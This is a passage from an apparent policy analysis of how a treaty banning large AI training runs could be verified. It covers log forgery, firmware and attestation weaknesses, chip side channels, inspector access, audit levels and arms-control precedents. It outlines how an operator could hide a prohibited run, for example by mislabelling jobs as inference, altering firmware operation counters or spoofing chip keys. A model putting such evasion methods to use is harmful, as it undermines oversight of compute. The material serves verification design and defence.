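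Falsifying records is easier for an operator who plans ahead than for one who starts after the training run. An operator that had already trained a model on 500 chips for 23 days would have to change the job log, the history of network settings, the backups and a storage log with about 560 hourly checkpoints to disguise the run. One that planned ahead could name the job "inference" at the start and skip the checkpoints, and hashing the log wouldn't expose the false name.

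Inspectors who overestimate how hard logs are to forge will put too much trust in a clean one. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the operator has broken the ban, and then they read a clean log. If a cheating operator could produce a clean log only one time in ten, their estimate should fall to about 1%, but if a cheating operator could always produce one, it should stay at 10%. Inspectors who assume the first case when the second is true would therefore underestimate the risk about ninefold.

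That error matters most if inspectors give up another safeguard in return for the log. Reading a doubtful log does little harm if the slow network links and power meters stay in place. If inspectors restore the fast network because the log shows no violations, the example facility could finish a prohibited run in 28 hours. Baker and colleagues reason that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheating state will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect.

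### Why firmware matters twice

Firmware settings show whether a chip's speed limits or network restrictions are on. Firmware also produces or protects much of the other evidence from a chip, so an operator who controls the firmware can falsify several kinds of evidence at once.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Nvidia's H100 already has telemetry counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Inspectors could use the operation counts to account for compute instead of estimating it from power readings. But the counters are accessible through firmware, and Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. If altered firmware understated every chip's operation count by 4%, the example facility could hide one run of 10^24 FLOP a month.

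An operator could also fake a chip's identity. A chip proves that it sent a message by signing it with a secret key stored inside the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. For example, an operator could move 500 chips to a secret site while another computer signed messages with their keys. Remote checks would miss this, but inspectors on site could still discover it by counting and examining the chips.

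### Four ways to check firmware

Inspectors could start by copying the firmware and comparing it with a version signed by the vendor. Any change to the file would invalidate the signature. A valid signature shows that the file came from whoever holds the vendor's key, but it doesn't show that the file is harmless or that the chip is running it. Inspectors may also distrust a vendor from a rival state. Chinese inspectors at an American facility would have little reason to rely on Nvidia's signature, and the same would be true of American inspectors in China and Huawei's. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could cancel the vendor's key and give the inspectors authority to approve firmware.

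Measuring the firmware at start-up gives better evidence of what the chip is running. The chip hashes each piece of software, and inspectors compare the hashes with a reference list. Baker and colleagues propose that if inspectors don't trust the vendor's list, both sides make one together by simulating a correct start on a protected computer. A related feature, secure boot, prevents the chip from running unapproved firmware, but owners can often switch it off.

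Both features depend on the first piece of firmware, because nothing earlier checks it. If that firmware is malicious, it can report the hash of the approved software while different software runs. The operator could also start the chips with approved firmware for an inspection and restart them with different firmware afterwards. Possible safeguards include a counter inside the chip that records any time spent running unapproved firmware, and an external electricity meter that shows whether the chip has been on continuously.

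In attestation, the chip signs a statement of what firmware it is running. The inspectors supply a new random number for each statement, so the operator can't reuse an old one. The H100 has the basic parts for this, including keys that Nvidia builds into the chip during manufacture. But the statement doesn't cover the job the chip is running. Baker and colleagues propose extending attestation to certificates that show which code and data produced a result. Each chip would also keep a secure count of its certificates, so inspectors could tell if the operator failed to hand one over. Researchers still need a reliable way to recognise model weights and data that the operator has disguised.

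The last option is to take sampled chips apart. A laboratory removes a chip's layers one at a time, scans each with an electron microscope and compares the result with the declared design. It can also read the memory that holds the first piece of firmware. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, but Baker and colleagues think laboratories could save time by working on several copies at once or scanning only the security components. If the inspectors don't trust the designer, they also have to search the declared design for hidden functions. They would need to check the chip's speed too, because a chip 4% faster than declared would allow as much hidden work as the altered counters.

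| Check | What it assumes about the vendor | What it assumes about the signing key | What it assumes about physical custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a copy with the signed version | It signed only harmless firmware | Nobody else can use the vendor's key | The copy really came from the chip |
| Measuring at start-up | The first piece of firmware is honest | Secure boot also needs a safe approval key | Nobody altered the chip or restarted it unnoticed |
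| Attestation | It kept no copy of the chip's key | The owner cannot extract the chip's key | The chip that answers is the one in the rack |
| Examining sampled hardware | It need not be honest, but must supply the design | No key is needed | Inspectors choose the chips and guard them on the way to the laboratory |

### How secure current chips are

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust enough. Individual researchers with small budgets have published attacks on products from several leading companies, targeting features that attestation relies on. Chip makers rarely invite leading outside laboratories to test their products, and Nvidia's AI chips lack a separate area used only for security. Baker and colleagues do not rule out that existing features are good enough.

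One reason for doubt is that designers built chip security features to protect cloud customers from other people using the same machines, but treaty inspectors need protection against tampering by the owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, quotes a RAND report as saying that existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The paper concludes that attestation able to withstand a state still needs research, although existing technology is getting closer.

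The same survey argues that chips don't have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. A state could open and alter individual chips, but the survey describes doing this to thousands as implausible. A greater concern, according to the survey, is that a state could insert a hidden function at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run.

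This reasoning is less reassuring for the training ban, because a state might need to alter only 128 chips, which could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months. If 128 of the example facility's 10,000 chips had been altered, inspectors would need to take apart about 233 to have a 95% chance of finding one. That would destroy about 2% of the facility's chips, worth $7 million at the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use. If a flaw had been built into every chip at the factory, the first sample would contain it, but the laboratory would still have to recognise it. In either case, inspectors might not find the evidence until the next inspection, which could be months after the run ended.

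Fixing weak chips could take years. Vendors can update some firmware, but they usually can't change the firmware that runs first after the chip is made, and they can't repair a flaw in the circuits. Replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. The delay and cost are a good reason to collect evidence with separate devices, as the proposals for sealed records do.

### What a false record has to agree with

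The main reply to the objection is that inspectors can check records against other evidence. An operator who hides 280,000 chip-hours of training has to record some other use for those hours, and each possible false entry conflicts with different evidence.

| False entry | Evidence that should conflict with it | What the operator would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The chips were idle | The run uses about 308 megawatt-hours, far more than idle chips would | Bypass or falsify the power meter |
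| The chips were broken | Power use, repair orders and purchases of spare parts | Hide the power use and forge the paperwork |
| The chips did inference | Outgoing traffic and reruns of the declared work | Produce answers that match when inspectors rerun the requests |
| A customer used them for weather simulation | Payments, the customer's staff and the simulation results | Invent a customer or recruit a real one |

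*The energy figure is a calculation for the example facility, at 1,100 watts per chip.*

The operator's best lie is probably that the chips were running inference, which also uses power. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, 280,000 chip-hours should produce about two trillion tokens. The operator could send random text to match that volume, but inspectors would catch this by rerunning the inference. Real answers would pass, but the operator has already used the chip time needed to produce them on training. It could copy old answers instead, so inspectors would have to look for repeats.

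If inspectors can't rerun jobs, a state can much more easily pass off training as inference. Power use and traffic volume could both look normal, so inspectors would depend on sensors that distinguish training from inference. Job records are therefore most useful when inspectors can test the work the records describe.

A conflict between two sources may come from a faulty meter or a clerk's mistake rather than cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond in steps, first asking for an explanation, then investigating, then demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary pause. A small discrepancy would then have consequences without immediately ending the treaty.

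### Which checks are independent

Extra evidence makes lying harder only if the operator has to falsify each source separately. If three independent checks each have a 50% chance of exposing a false record, there is a 12.5% chance that all three will miss it. If all three depend on the same altered firmware, they may fail together, leaving the chance of missing the record at 50%.

Many records in a data centre are less independent than they look. One team of administrators may be able to change the job log, the storage log and the network history. Telemetry, operation counters and attestation all depend on the chip's own security, so a design flaw could undermine all three on all 10,000 chips. An electricity bill and the inspectors' own meter have different owners, which helps to expose tampering. But both record only energy, so they wouldn't reveal that a job labelled inference was training,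 and neither would chip counts or purchase records.

The inspectors' own sensors and network taps are independent of the operator's software, except where they rely on a reference recording that the operator could corrupt. Reruns are partly independent, because the operator supplies the data but can't change it once a tap has hashed it. All three depend on the state continuing to let inspectors in.

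National intelligence doesn't need that permission. Spies, intercepted messages and satellites might reveal a hidden project, but Harack and colleagues don't expect these sources to be reliable, partly because states change their security practices. They conclude that national intelligence can help test a state's declarations but can't by itself verify that the state is following rules on computation. Intelligence is also hard to share, since a state that reveals how it learned something may lose the source.

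### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff can provide evidence that doesn't come from the machines. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. A technician who knew that a row of chips was busy in March could then see that the operator had declared it idle, and could report the false declaration at the next meeting. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their answers, with agreed limits on the questions to protect secrets.

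Whether insiders report a violation depends on how many know about it and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With only ten people, it would be about 10%. A state would also choose those ten carefully and watch them, so their decisions wouldn't be independent.

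A run just above the treaty's limit might need far fewer people than GPT-4 did, and AI tools that write code could reduce the number further. But falsifying the evidence would need extra people to change the logs, tamper with the meters or alter the firmware, so more elaborate deception creates more potential witnesses. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to a chip's design, because it requires several approvals.

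Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The more cautious judgment seems right when a state can threaten employees and their families. These methods are still worth having early on, because they need no new hardware.

### How much assurance auditors could give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an outside audit of an AI company can justify. The levels are designed mainly for checking companies' safety and security claims, but the paper describes the highest as "treaty-grade".

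| Level | Evidence about computing use | What auditors could still miss | Estimate of readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment | Available |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training logs and records of how the company allocates its chips | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin, and continuous monitoring | Tampered monitoring equipment or chips | Possibly early 2027 |
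| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, attestation, destructive testing of sampled chips and unannounced visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

An auditor at AAL-2 sees many of the records a treaty inspector would want, but could still miss a secret training run. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower levels will have to take claims about computing use largely on trust. Auditors at AAL-3 should be able to detect major undisclosed runs if compute accounting works well enough, but they would still be assuming that their monitoring equipment is sound.

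AAL-4 drops that assumption. Several audit teams would check the same company. The teams would be chosen separately and would share no equipment or suppliers. Other specialists would try to defeat the checks, and the company's staff could earn rewards for reporting unaccounted-for computing power.

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. Their dates for both levels depend on significant investment starting soon. Late 2027 is also the earliest date in Scher and colleagues' forecast for secure chip mechanisms, well before the 2030 that Harack and colleagues imply.

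Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year, while the example facility's chips alone cost about $300 million. Getting access may be harder. At AAL-4, a company would have to let several outside teams inspect its training data and model weights, and its chip supplier might have to disclose parts of its designs.

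## What disclosure would cost companies and states

A company that hires auditors can choose them and bind them by contract, but under a treaty it would show its records to officials from rival states. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have the technical body share information about declared training runs with the American and Chinese governments, so that each could check compliance for itself. A developer in France or India would then disclose its training plans to the two countries that lead the industry.

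Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could lead to leaks of sensitive information. Competitors could learn trade secrets, strangers could see customers' private data, other governments could learn military secrets, and attackers could find ways to rob or sabotage the facility. The risk depends heavily on what inspectors read.

| What inspectors read | What it could reveal | Who could lose most |
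|---|---|---|
| Job records | Rough model size, timing of experiments, customers, spare capacity | The operator and its customers |
| Storage logs | Exact model size, how often new versions appear, project names | The developer |
| Network settings | Which machines control the others and how to reach them | The operator and any military user |
| Firmware | Security flaws | The chip vendor and everyone who uses its chips |
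| Code | Methods of training and running models | The developer |
| Training data | Personal, medical, banking or classified information | The people and agencies it describes |
| Weights | The model itself | The developer, or the state if the model is military |

### What each kind of record gives away

Job records can be revealing even without names. If an inference service used 20 of the example facility's 78 groups in March and 35 in April, its use of computing rose by 75%, which competitors and investors would like to know. A customer negotiating a price would like to know that a third of the chips were idle. A sudden rise in an army's use might warn an opponent of an operation.

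An inspector can also use the records to work out the maximum size of a model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, so a model that runs on them at 16 bits per weight has at most 640 billion weights. A storage log gives a more precise figure, because a 200 GB file of 16-bit weights holds 100 billion of them.

Job names and file paths can reveal information unrelated to computing. *Interactive Analytical Processing in Big Data Systems* (2012) describes logs from Facebook and from companies in e-commerce, telecommunications, media and retail. The logs recorded job names and file paths alongside durations and data sizes. They came from clusters that analysed business data and did not train AI, but a job name at an AI facility today could just as easily reveal an unannounced product.

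Network settings matter more to attackers than to competitors. Inspectors need to know which chips could communicate and how fast, but a file that records this may also contain the addresses of the machines that control the network, which an attacker would want.

Operators usually don't own the firmware on their chips. A Chinese operator of Nvidia chips may have no right to show Nvidia's code to anyone, and Nvidia would not be a party to the treaty. An inspector who found a flaw in the H100's firmware might also be able to attack any facility that uses H100s, possibly including some in the inspector's own country. Inspectors can avoid most of this risk by comparing a hash of the firmware with a reference list, which shows them only the version. An attacker could still learn from the version which published flaws the operator hasn't fixed. Inspectors need the full code mainly when they distrust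 the vendor, and a vendor from a rival state is probably the least willing to provide it.

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it, which *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) estimates can cost up to tens of millions of dollars. A training ban would make stolen weights more valuable, because nobody could lawfully train a replacement for a model above the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many are free to download, so theft matters for the rest. Disclosing code would also create a problem for the treaty, because an inspector who reads efficient training code learns methods that a cheating state could use.

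### How strong the evidence of harm is

Most of these losses are inferred from what the records contain. The better-documented cases show owners limiting access because they feared a leak. Google wanted outside researchers to study logs of real work on its machines, but Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein, in *Obfuscatory obscanturism* (2012), warned that releasing them could disclose confidential information. They cited data that Netflix had released for a public contest, which had disclosed such information. Google systematically obscured the sensitive parts of its logs before releasing them.

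States have been more obstructive. Harack and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose how his security services worked and so help foreign powers attack his regime. They also name the risk to biotechnology companies' trade secrets as one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system.

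Harack and colleagues focus on national security and do not fully explore the losses to companies and individuals. They expect that methods that can reassure armies and intelligence services could usually protect commercial and personal information too. This seems right for stolen weights or code, but a company can also be hurt by disclosures that would matter little to an army, such as a fall in the number of chips serving its customers.

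### What inspectors can learn from the hardware

Inspectors who see only the hardware still learn things that a state may want to hide, even though they never read code or customers' data. In wartime, the draft treaty's register of chip locations would be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a state persistently breaks the treaty. Harack and colleagues note that locations could also help someone plan a cyberattack, and that inspections can expose a state that has been bluffing about its strength.

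How much a state loses depends on what its rivals already know. Harack and colleagues point out that inspections reveal no secrets if intelligence agencies have already discovered everything the inspectors would see. Intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, so declaring its address gives away little. Declaring a military cluster of 20 chips in an ordinary office building would give away much more, and the draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would cover such a cluster.

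A probe that measures electrical current so that inspectors can recognise training might also tell them which model is running. *Energon* (2025) reports that when an Nvidia A40, a data-centre chip, ran inference on different language models, the pattern of its power readings varied with the number of layers and attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer). *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes an attacker who used rapid power readings from GPUs, both on-premises and in the cloud, to distinguish families of models and variants within them.

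Horvath and colleagues tried to recover weights from the electromagnetic signals that chips emit. With a probe placed close to a small Nvidia chip, they recovered weights from a simple two-layer network. They then ran a language model with about one billion weights on an Nvidia gaming card and put an antenna one metre away, behind glass. The signal showed how many tokens the model generated and gave an indication of how many requests it processed together.

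Weights were much harder to recover at that distance. Horvath and colleagues assumed the attacker knew seven weights in a set of eight, which left 5,106 possible values for the last one. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked near the top. They say this attack is not yet practical, and that copying a whole model remains difficult even from close range. But an attacker might not need the whole model, because companies often adapt a freely available model by changing a small subset of its weights, and only those would be secret. Adapting existing models is also one of the few kinds of training the draft treaty would still allow, up to 10^23 FLOP.

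A metal enclosure would help protect the operator from inspectors by stopping the signals from reaching a distant antenna. Scher and Thiergart proposed putting one around each group of chips to block hidden radios, so it would also help protect inspectors against radios the operator might hide. It wouldn't protect against someone who opened it to fit a probe.

Anyone who can get that close could also leave a device behind. Putting a probe on every chip would place 10,000 pieces of equipment from a partly foreign team inside the facility's power system. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet network taps and sensors extensively and to restrict what these devices can do. They also warn that taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key, and either could weaken the facility's security. The strongest taps would require changes to networking hardware whose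 designs are commercial secrets.

The most dangerous equipment would be remote controls that can shut chips down. The draft treaty allows for such controls, which would let its Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. An attacker who took over these controls could switch off a country's AI services. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, which would make abuse harder but also slow the response to a real breach.

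Physical access exposes sensitive information, though it does less damage than access to code and weights. Learning a model's size from measurements on a power cable is worth far less than obtaining the model. A state that operates military AI may still consider the list of facility locations the most damaging thing to disclose.

### What the protections give up

Article IV of the draft would have inspectors read training code and data under supervision, without removing data or storage devices. The facility would log their access in a way that suits the material's sensitivity and guard against copying. The commentary says these rules should protect personal and medical information, classified data, trade secrets and banking records. If the state doesn't give inspectors enough access, the technical body can refuse the training run.

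The ban on removing storage devices protects model weights well. A 200 GB model would fit on a memory stick, but nobody could memorise it. Ideas are harder to protect, because an expert could remember the few settings that make a training method work and write them down later.

The ban on removing data would also make it harder to detect a run split across several sites, because inspectors have to compare the sites' logs. To allow this, the treaty could let inspectors take away a short list of large jobs with their times and chip counts. Even if the list included every job big enough to break the 10^23 FLOP cap, the example facility's list would have at most 514 lines a month, so the operator could check each one before the list left the building.

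Supervision also reveals inspectors' suspicions to the operator, who can see from the log what they read. If inspectors open three storage records from the same weekend, a cheating operator knows which weekend to explain. Inspectors could hide their interest by also opening records they don't need, but they would then see more of the operator's secrets.

These rules cover only declared training runs. Article VII, which would govern the example facility, has no comparable list of protections. Its commentary says that verification methods should be secure and, where possible, narrow in scope. It also allows lighter treatment at sensitive sites, which could mean more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues recognise that other states might find this unfair. Lighter treatment would also give a state that wanted to hide a training run a reason to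 call the facility sensitive.

Keeping AI chips away from unrelated secrets would avoid some of these conflicts. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres apart from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less irrelevant information. This is easiest for new buildings. Scher and colleagues note that operators now often keep AI chips alongside other hardware, and moving them might be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site.

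Operators could also provide only monthly totals of chip-hours for inference, maintenance and idle time. These would reveal little about any customer, but inspectors would have no individual jobs to test. Operators could instead provide complete records after a delay, which would protect commercial plans. But if the delay were three months, a state could finish a 28-hour run and use the model for about that long before inspectors saw the entry.

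Random checks are less likely to expose small customers than large ones. With 76 random picks a month, inspectors have about a 7% chance of seeing a customer that uses ten chips all month and a 95% chance of seeing one that uses 389. The operator's main service would appear in almost every sample.

### Which parts of a job log inspectors need

Operators can remove or disguise much of a job log and still let inspectors account for chip-hours. The table shows which fields they can remove or disguise at the example facility.

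| Field | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end times | Show with real dates | Inspectors can compare them with the power meter |
| Number and type of chips | Show | They give the job's chip-hours |
| Servers used | Show | They link the job to sensor alarms and random checks |
| Type of work | Show, then test | The label is only the operator's claim |
| Job number | Replace with a permanent code | It prevents double counting |
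| Customer or team | Replace with a permanent code | It shows whether one customer split a run into small jobs |
| File paths | Replace with permanent codes | They link jobs that used the same checkpoint |
| Amount of data written | Show in broad bands | Checkpoints stand out, but exact sizes give away model size |
| Failures and restarts | Show for large jobs | Chips that restart together suggest training |
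| Chip utilisation | Withhold unless there is a dispute | It can explain odd readings but shows how efficient the operator is |
| Job name | Withhold | The operator can write anything here |
| Priority, waiting time and price | Withhold | They have commercial value but don't affect the size of a run |

*This division is worked out for the example. Article VII leaves such choices to the technical body.*

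The codes have to stay the same from month to month and from table to table, or records may be impossible to match. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026), a study of AI facilities' electricity demand, uses a public log from 17 clusters that includes chip-hours, job types and chip types. It matched only 47% of 77.8 million records of running jobs with records of scheduling delays, covering 59% of the chip-hours. The gap was in that one link between records, not in the chip-hour totals. But inspectors who could follow only 59% of chip-hours from a job to its files would have little chance of ruling out a hidden run.

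That log also gives day numbers instead of dates, so the researchers could not compare it with the calendar or the weather. Inspectors would have the same trouble comparing such a log with their power meter readings. They could try shifting one set of figures in time until its peaks lined up with the other's. If that worked, they would know the dates, and anyone else with dated power readings could find them the same way.

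Codes also do little to hide a well-known customer. If one code accounts for 40% of the work and everyone knows who the facility's biggest customer is, the inspectors know whose records they are reading. The operator could give that customer several codes, but that would also hide a run split among them. As a compromise, a trusted computer could keep the list of names and reveal to inspectors only whether two codes belong to the same customer.

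Even this reduced log would show the main service growing from 20 groups to 35. Operators who find that unacceptable could seal the log with hashes and let trusted computers test it. Many others could probably tolerate the reduced log, because it contains no code, weights or users' questions.

### Where inspectors work next

Even with all these measures, inspectors would still remember some of what they learned, and competitors would pay well for it. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 article by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, puts the salaries of inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. It estimates that senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The article gives no source for these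 figures, but even the lowest engineer salary in its range is almost four times the highest inspector salary.

The OPCW also limits employment to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this already causes it to lose expertise. Under a similar limit for AI inspectors, people who had read several companies' code would regularly leave and need new jobs.

Higher pay would help recruit and keep inspectors. A thousand inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $500 million a year, less than the price of the chips in two facilities like the example. The ban might also lower the salaries companies offer, since it would end much of the work they now pay so much for.

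A treaty could also make inspectors wait before joining an AI company. Paying them in full for a two-year wait after seven years of service would add about 29% to the salary bill. But an inspector earning $130,000 would give up at least $740,000 over the two years compared with the lowest industry salary in the article, so some candidates would refuse the job. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, which suggests that many technical secrets would be out of date by the end of the wait. But those secrets would stay valuable for longer if the treaty slowed progress as intended.

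Waiting periods don't stop inspectors from passing what they learn to their own governments. The US and Chinese governments would expect reports from the inspectors they send to approve training runs. Vetting might identify someone likely to sell secrets to a company, but it can't remove an inspector's duty to their own state. The inspected state could demand the right to reject individual inspectors, but it might use that right to keep out the experts most likely to recognise disguised training.

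## How much access states have granted and might grant

Long before AI, inspected states worried about what inspectors would tell their own governments. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this worry is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance, but it may also show a rival how to win a war or an arms race. If any monitoring thorough enough to show compliance would also reveal too much, the states keep arming, although both would be better off with an agreement.

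### The trade-off between transparency and security

In each period of Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can secretly try to build a weapon. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state will comply only if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here S is the benefit the agreement creates, which a cheat stands to lose, G is the gain from success compared with being punished, and k is what a state loses just by trying. Suppose S is 20, G is 50 and k is 1, in arbitrary units. A state with a 10% chance of success per period will comply if the chance of detection is at least 11%. If its chance of success is 30%, that threshold rises to 57%.

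The formula gives a minimum level of monitoring. Monitoring also has a maximum level, because the monitoring state learns things it could use in a conflict. Above that level, the monitoring state would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state can foresee this and will refuse monitoring above the maximum. Coe and Vaynman conclude that an agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

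Access to job records would raise the chance of detecting cheating, but how high that chance needs to be depends on what a state would gain. A single run just above 10^24 FLOP might gain it little, since dozens of existing models used more. A run of 10^26 FLOP might gain it much more, but at the draft treaty's rate it would occupy all 10,000 chips in the example facility for about 117 days, compared with about 28 hours for the smaller run. Inspectors who read the logs monthly would have several chances to notice the larger run while it was under way, but they would usually learn of the smaller one after it had finished.

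The most access a state would grant depends on what other secrets inspectors could learn while collecting evidence. Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to reduce a state's security more at military bases and weapons factories than at civilian sites in a country with a free press. A rival's army would learn very little from a list of jobs run by a commercial inference service, but the rival could use training code to improve its own AI, the capability the treaty restricts. By this reasoning, a state might be much more willing to let inspectors read a reduced job log than code.

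Coe and Vaynman test their theory on several periods of history. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in yards that spies could watch. They did not agree to limit air forces, partly because a factory making civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared that inspections would also reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Intelligence agencies can probably find a large data centre, as they could a battleship. But outsiders need the host's help to tell permitted workloads from prohibited ones, much as they did with the output of aircraft factories.

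States can misjudge how much inspections would hurt them. In the 1980s the Soviet leadership dropped its opposition to missile inspections after coming to believe that its military opposed them mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Technical fixes also have little effect on a government that doesn't want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides have to be open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how they would enforce it.

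### Missile data and nuclear accounts

Rival states have sometimes given each other data from inside their most important weapons. Article X of START I required each side to broadcast sensor readings from its missiles during test flights and to give the other side recordings afterwards. According to Scher and colleagues, the exchange covered almost all such data, and each side also had to supply any playback equipment and formatting details needed to interpret it. Under a separate classified agreement, they exchanged the coordinates of their declared strategic arms.

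The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange missile flight data under START I because the treaty limited the total weight that missiles could carry and attributed a number of warheads to each type, and satellites could not measure either. New START, signed in 2010, dropped the limit on weight and narrowed the exchange to an equal number of launches for each side, with at most five a year. The two sides disclosed less once they needed less to check the limits, which suggests that negotiators should set a treaty's rules before deciding which records to require.

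Under START I, rivals shared sensitive data from missile test flights, but this is only a limited precedent for sharing job records. Each side could pick up the other's broadcasts with its own antennas and compare them with the recordings it was given. Scheduler logs are not broadcast, so inspectors would need a network tap or a sensor as a second source. Data centres also produce records continuously, while test flights are occasional.

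States can also withdraw access they have granted. Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. If a state similarly stopped sharing job records, other states would immediately lose the ability to see what it was computing.

Nuclear safeguards offer a closer precedent for giving inspectors access to an operator's records. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153, a state must make sure that nuclear operators keep two kinds of records for at least five years. Accounting records list the nuclear material at a facility and every change in its quantity. Operating records include the data used to establish those changes and to calibrate the instruments. Inspectors may read both and make their own measurements.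 The IAEA must protect commercial secrets, and a state can ask it to examine especially sensitive design information on the premises instead of taking a copy.

States accepted these rules so that they could have civilian nuclear industries while forgoing weapons. The IAEA now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. A training ban would offer states a similar bargain, since they could keep running their chips in return for showing what the chips do.

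The comparison between chip-hours and plutonium is weaker when inspectors check the accounts. If an operator removed plutonium in March, inspectors could still detect the loss in June by weighing what remains. But chips that spent 280,000 chip-hours on a prohibited run in March would look the same in June, so inspectors could check the account only against sensor readings or sealed data from the time.

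The United States and China are two of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, and the treaty does not oblige these five to accept IAEA safeguards. Both countries have let the IAEA inspect selected civilian facilities, but under voluntary agreements. The nuclear precedent is therefore weakest for the two countries that matter most to a training ban.

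### Watching the factory gate

Verification of the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, depended much less on seeing inside factories. For thirteen years, the United States kept thirty inspectors living beside a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, where they watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors could weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a relevant missile, and in some cases X-ray it, but could not enter the site.

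The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. American officials then proposed entry to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. They knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations from this system, but thought it would reveal enough.

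That sensor is a good precedent for the sealed records described earlier, since it let inspectors check one fact while the rest stayed secret. Watching the gate works less well for AI, because a missile has to leave the factory to be useful, whereas a state can train and use a model in the same data centre. Perimeter inspectors could measure power, heat and network traffic, but Scher and colleagues think reasonable assurance would probably take some combination of cameras, inspectors on site and mechanisms in the chips.

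### Covered computers and a rejected protocol

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors more access to private industry. They have a general right to examine records they consider relevant to their task. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of a site where it suspects a breach. Governments accepted this access partly because the convention lets the host protect unrelated secrets through managed access.

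The rules for challenge inspections allow the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned or controlled substances are present. The host can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. If it gives less than full access, it has to make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way.

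Several of these measures would suit a data centre. Testing a sample only for listed chemicals is like a replay that reports only a pass or a fail, and choosing buildings at random is like choosing chip-hours at random. But an inspector at a chemical plant can still swab a pipe after the host has switched off the computers, whereas in a data centre the computers hold most of the evidence. A training ban that copied the list unchanged would let the operator hide that evidence.

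The convention's timetable would also need to change. A host can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site. The example facility could finish a prohibited run in just over a quarter of that time.

Governments have also kept the option to refuse inspections. The American law that implements the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. In the convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use formal challenges when a great power backs the suspected violator.

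Negotiators failed to agree on inspections for biological weapons. A draft protocol to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention would have combined declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it in July 2001, after six years of negotiations. American officials objected that the protocol would not improve their ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter cheating, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

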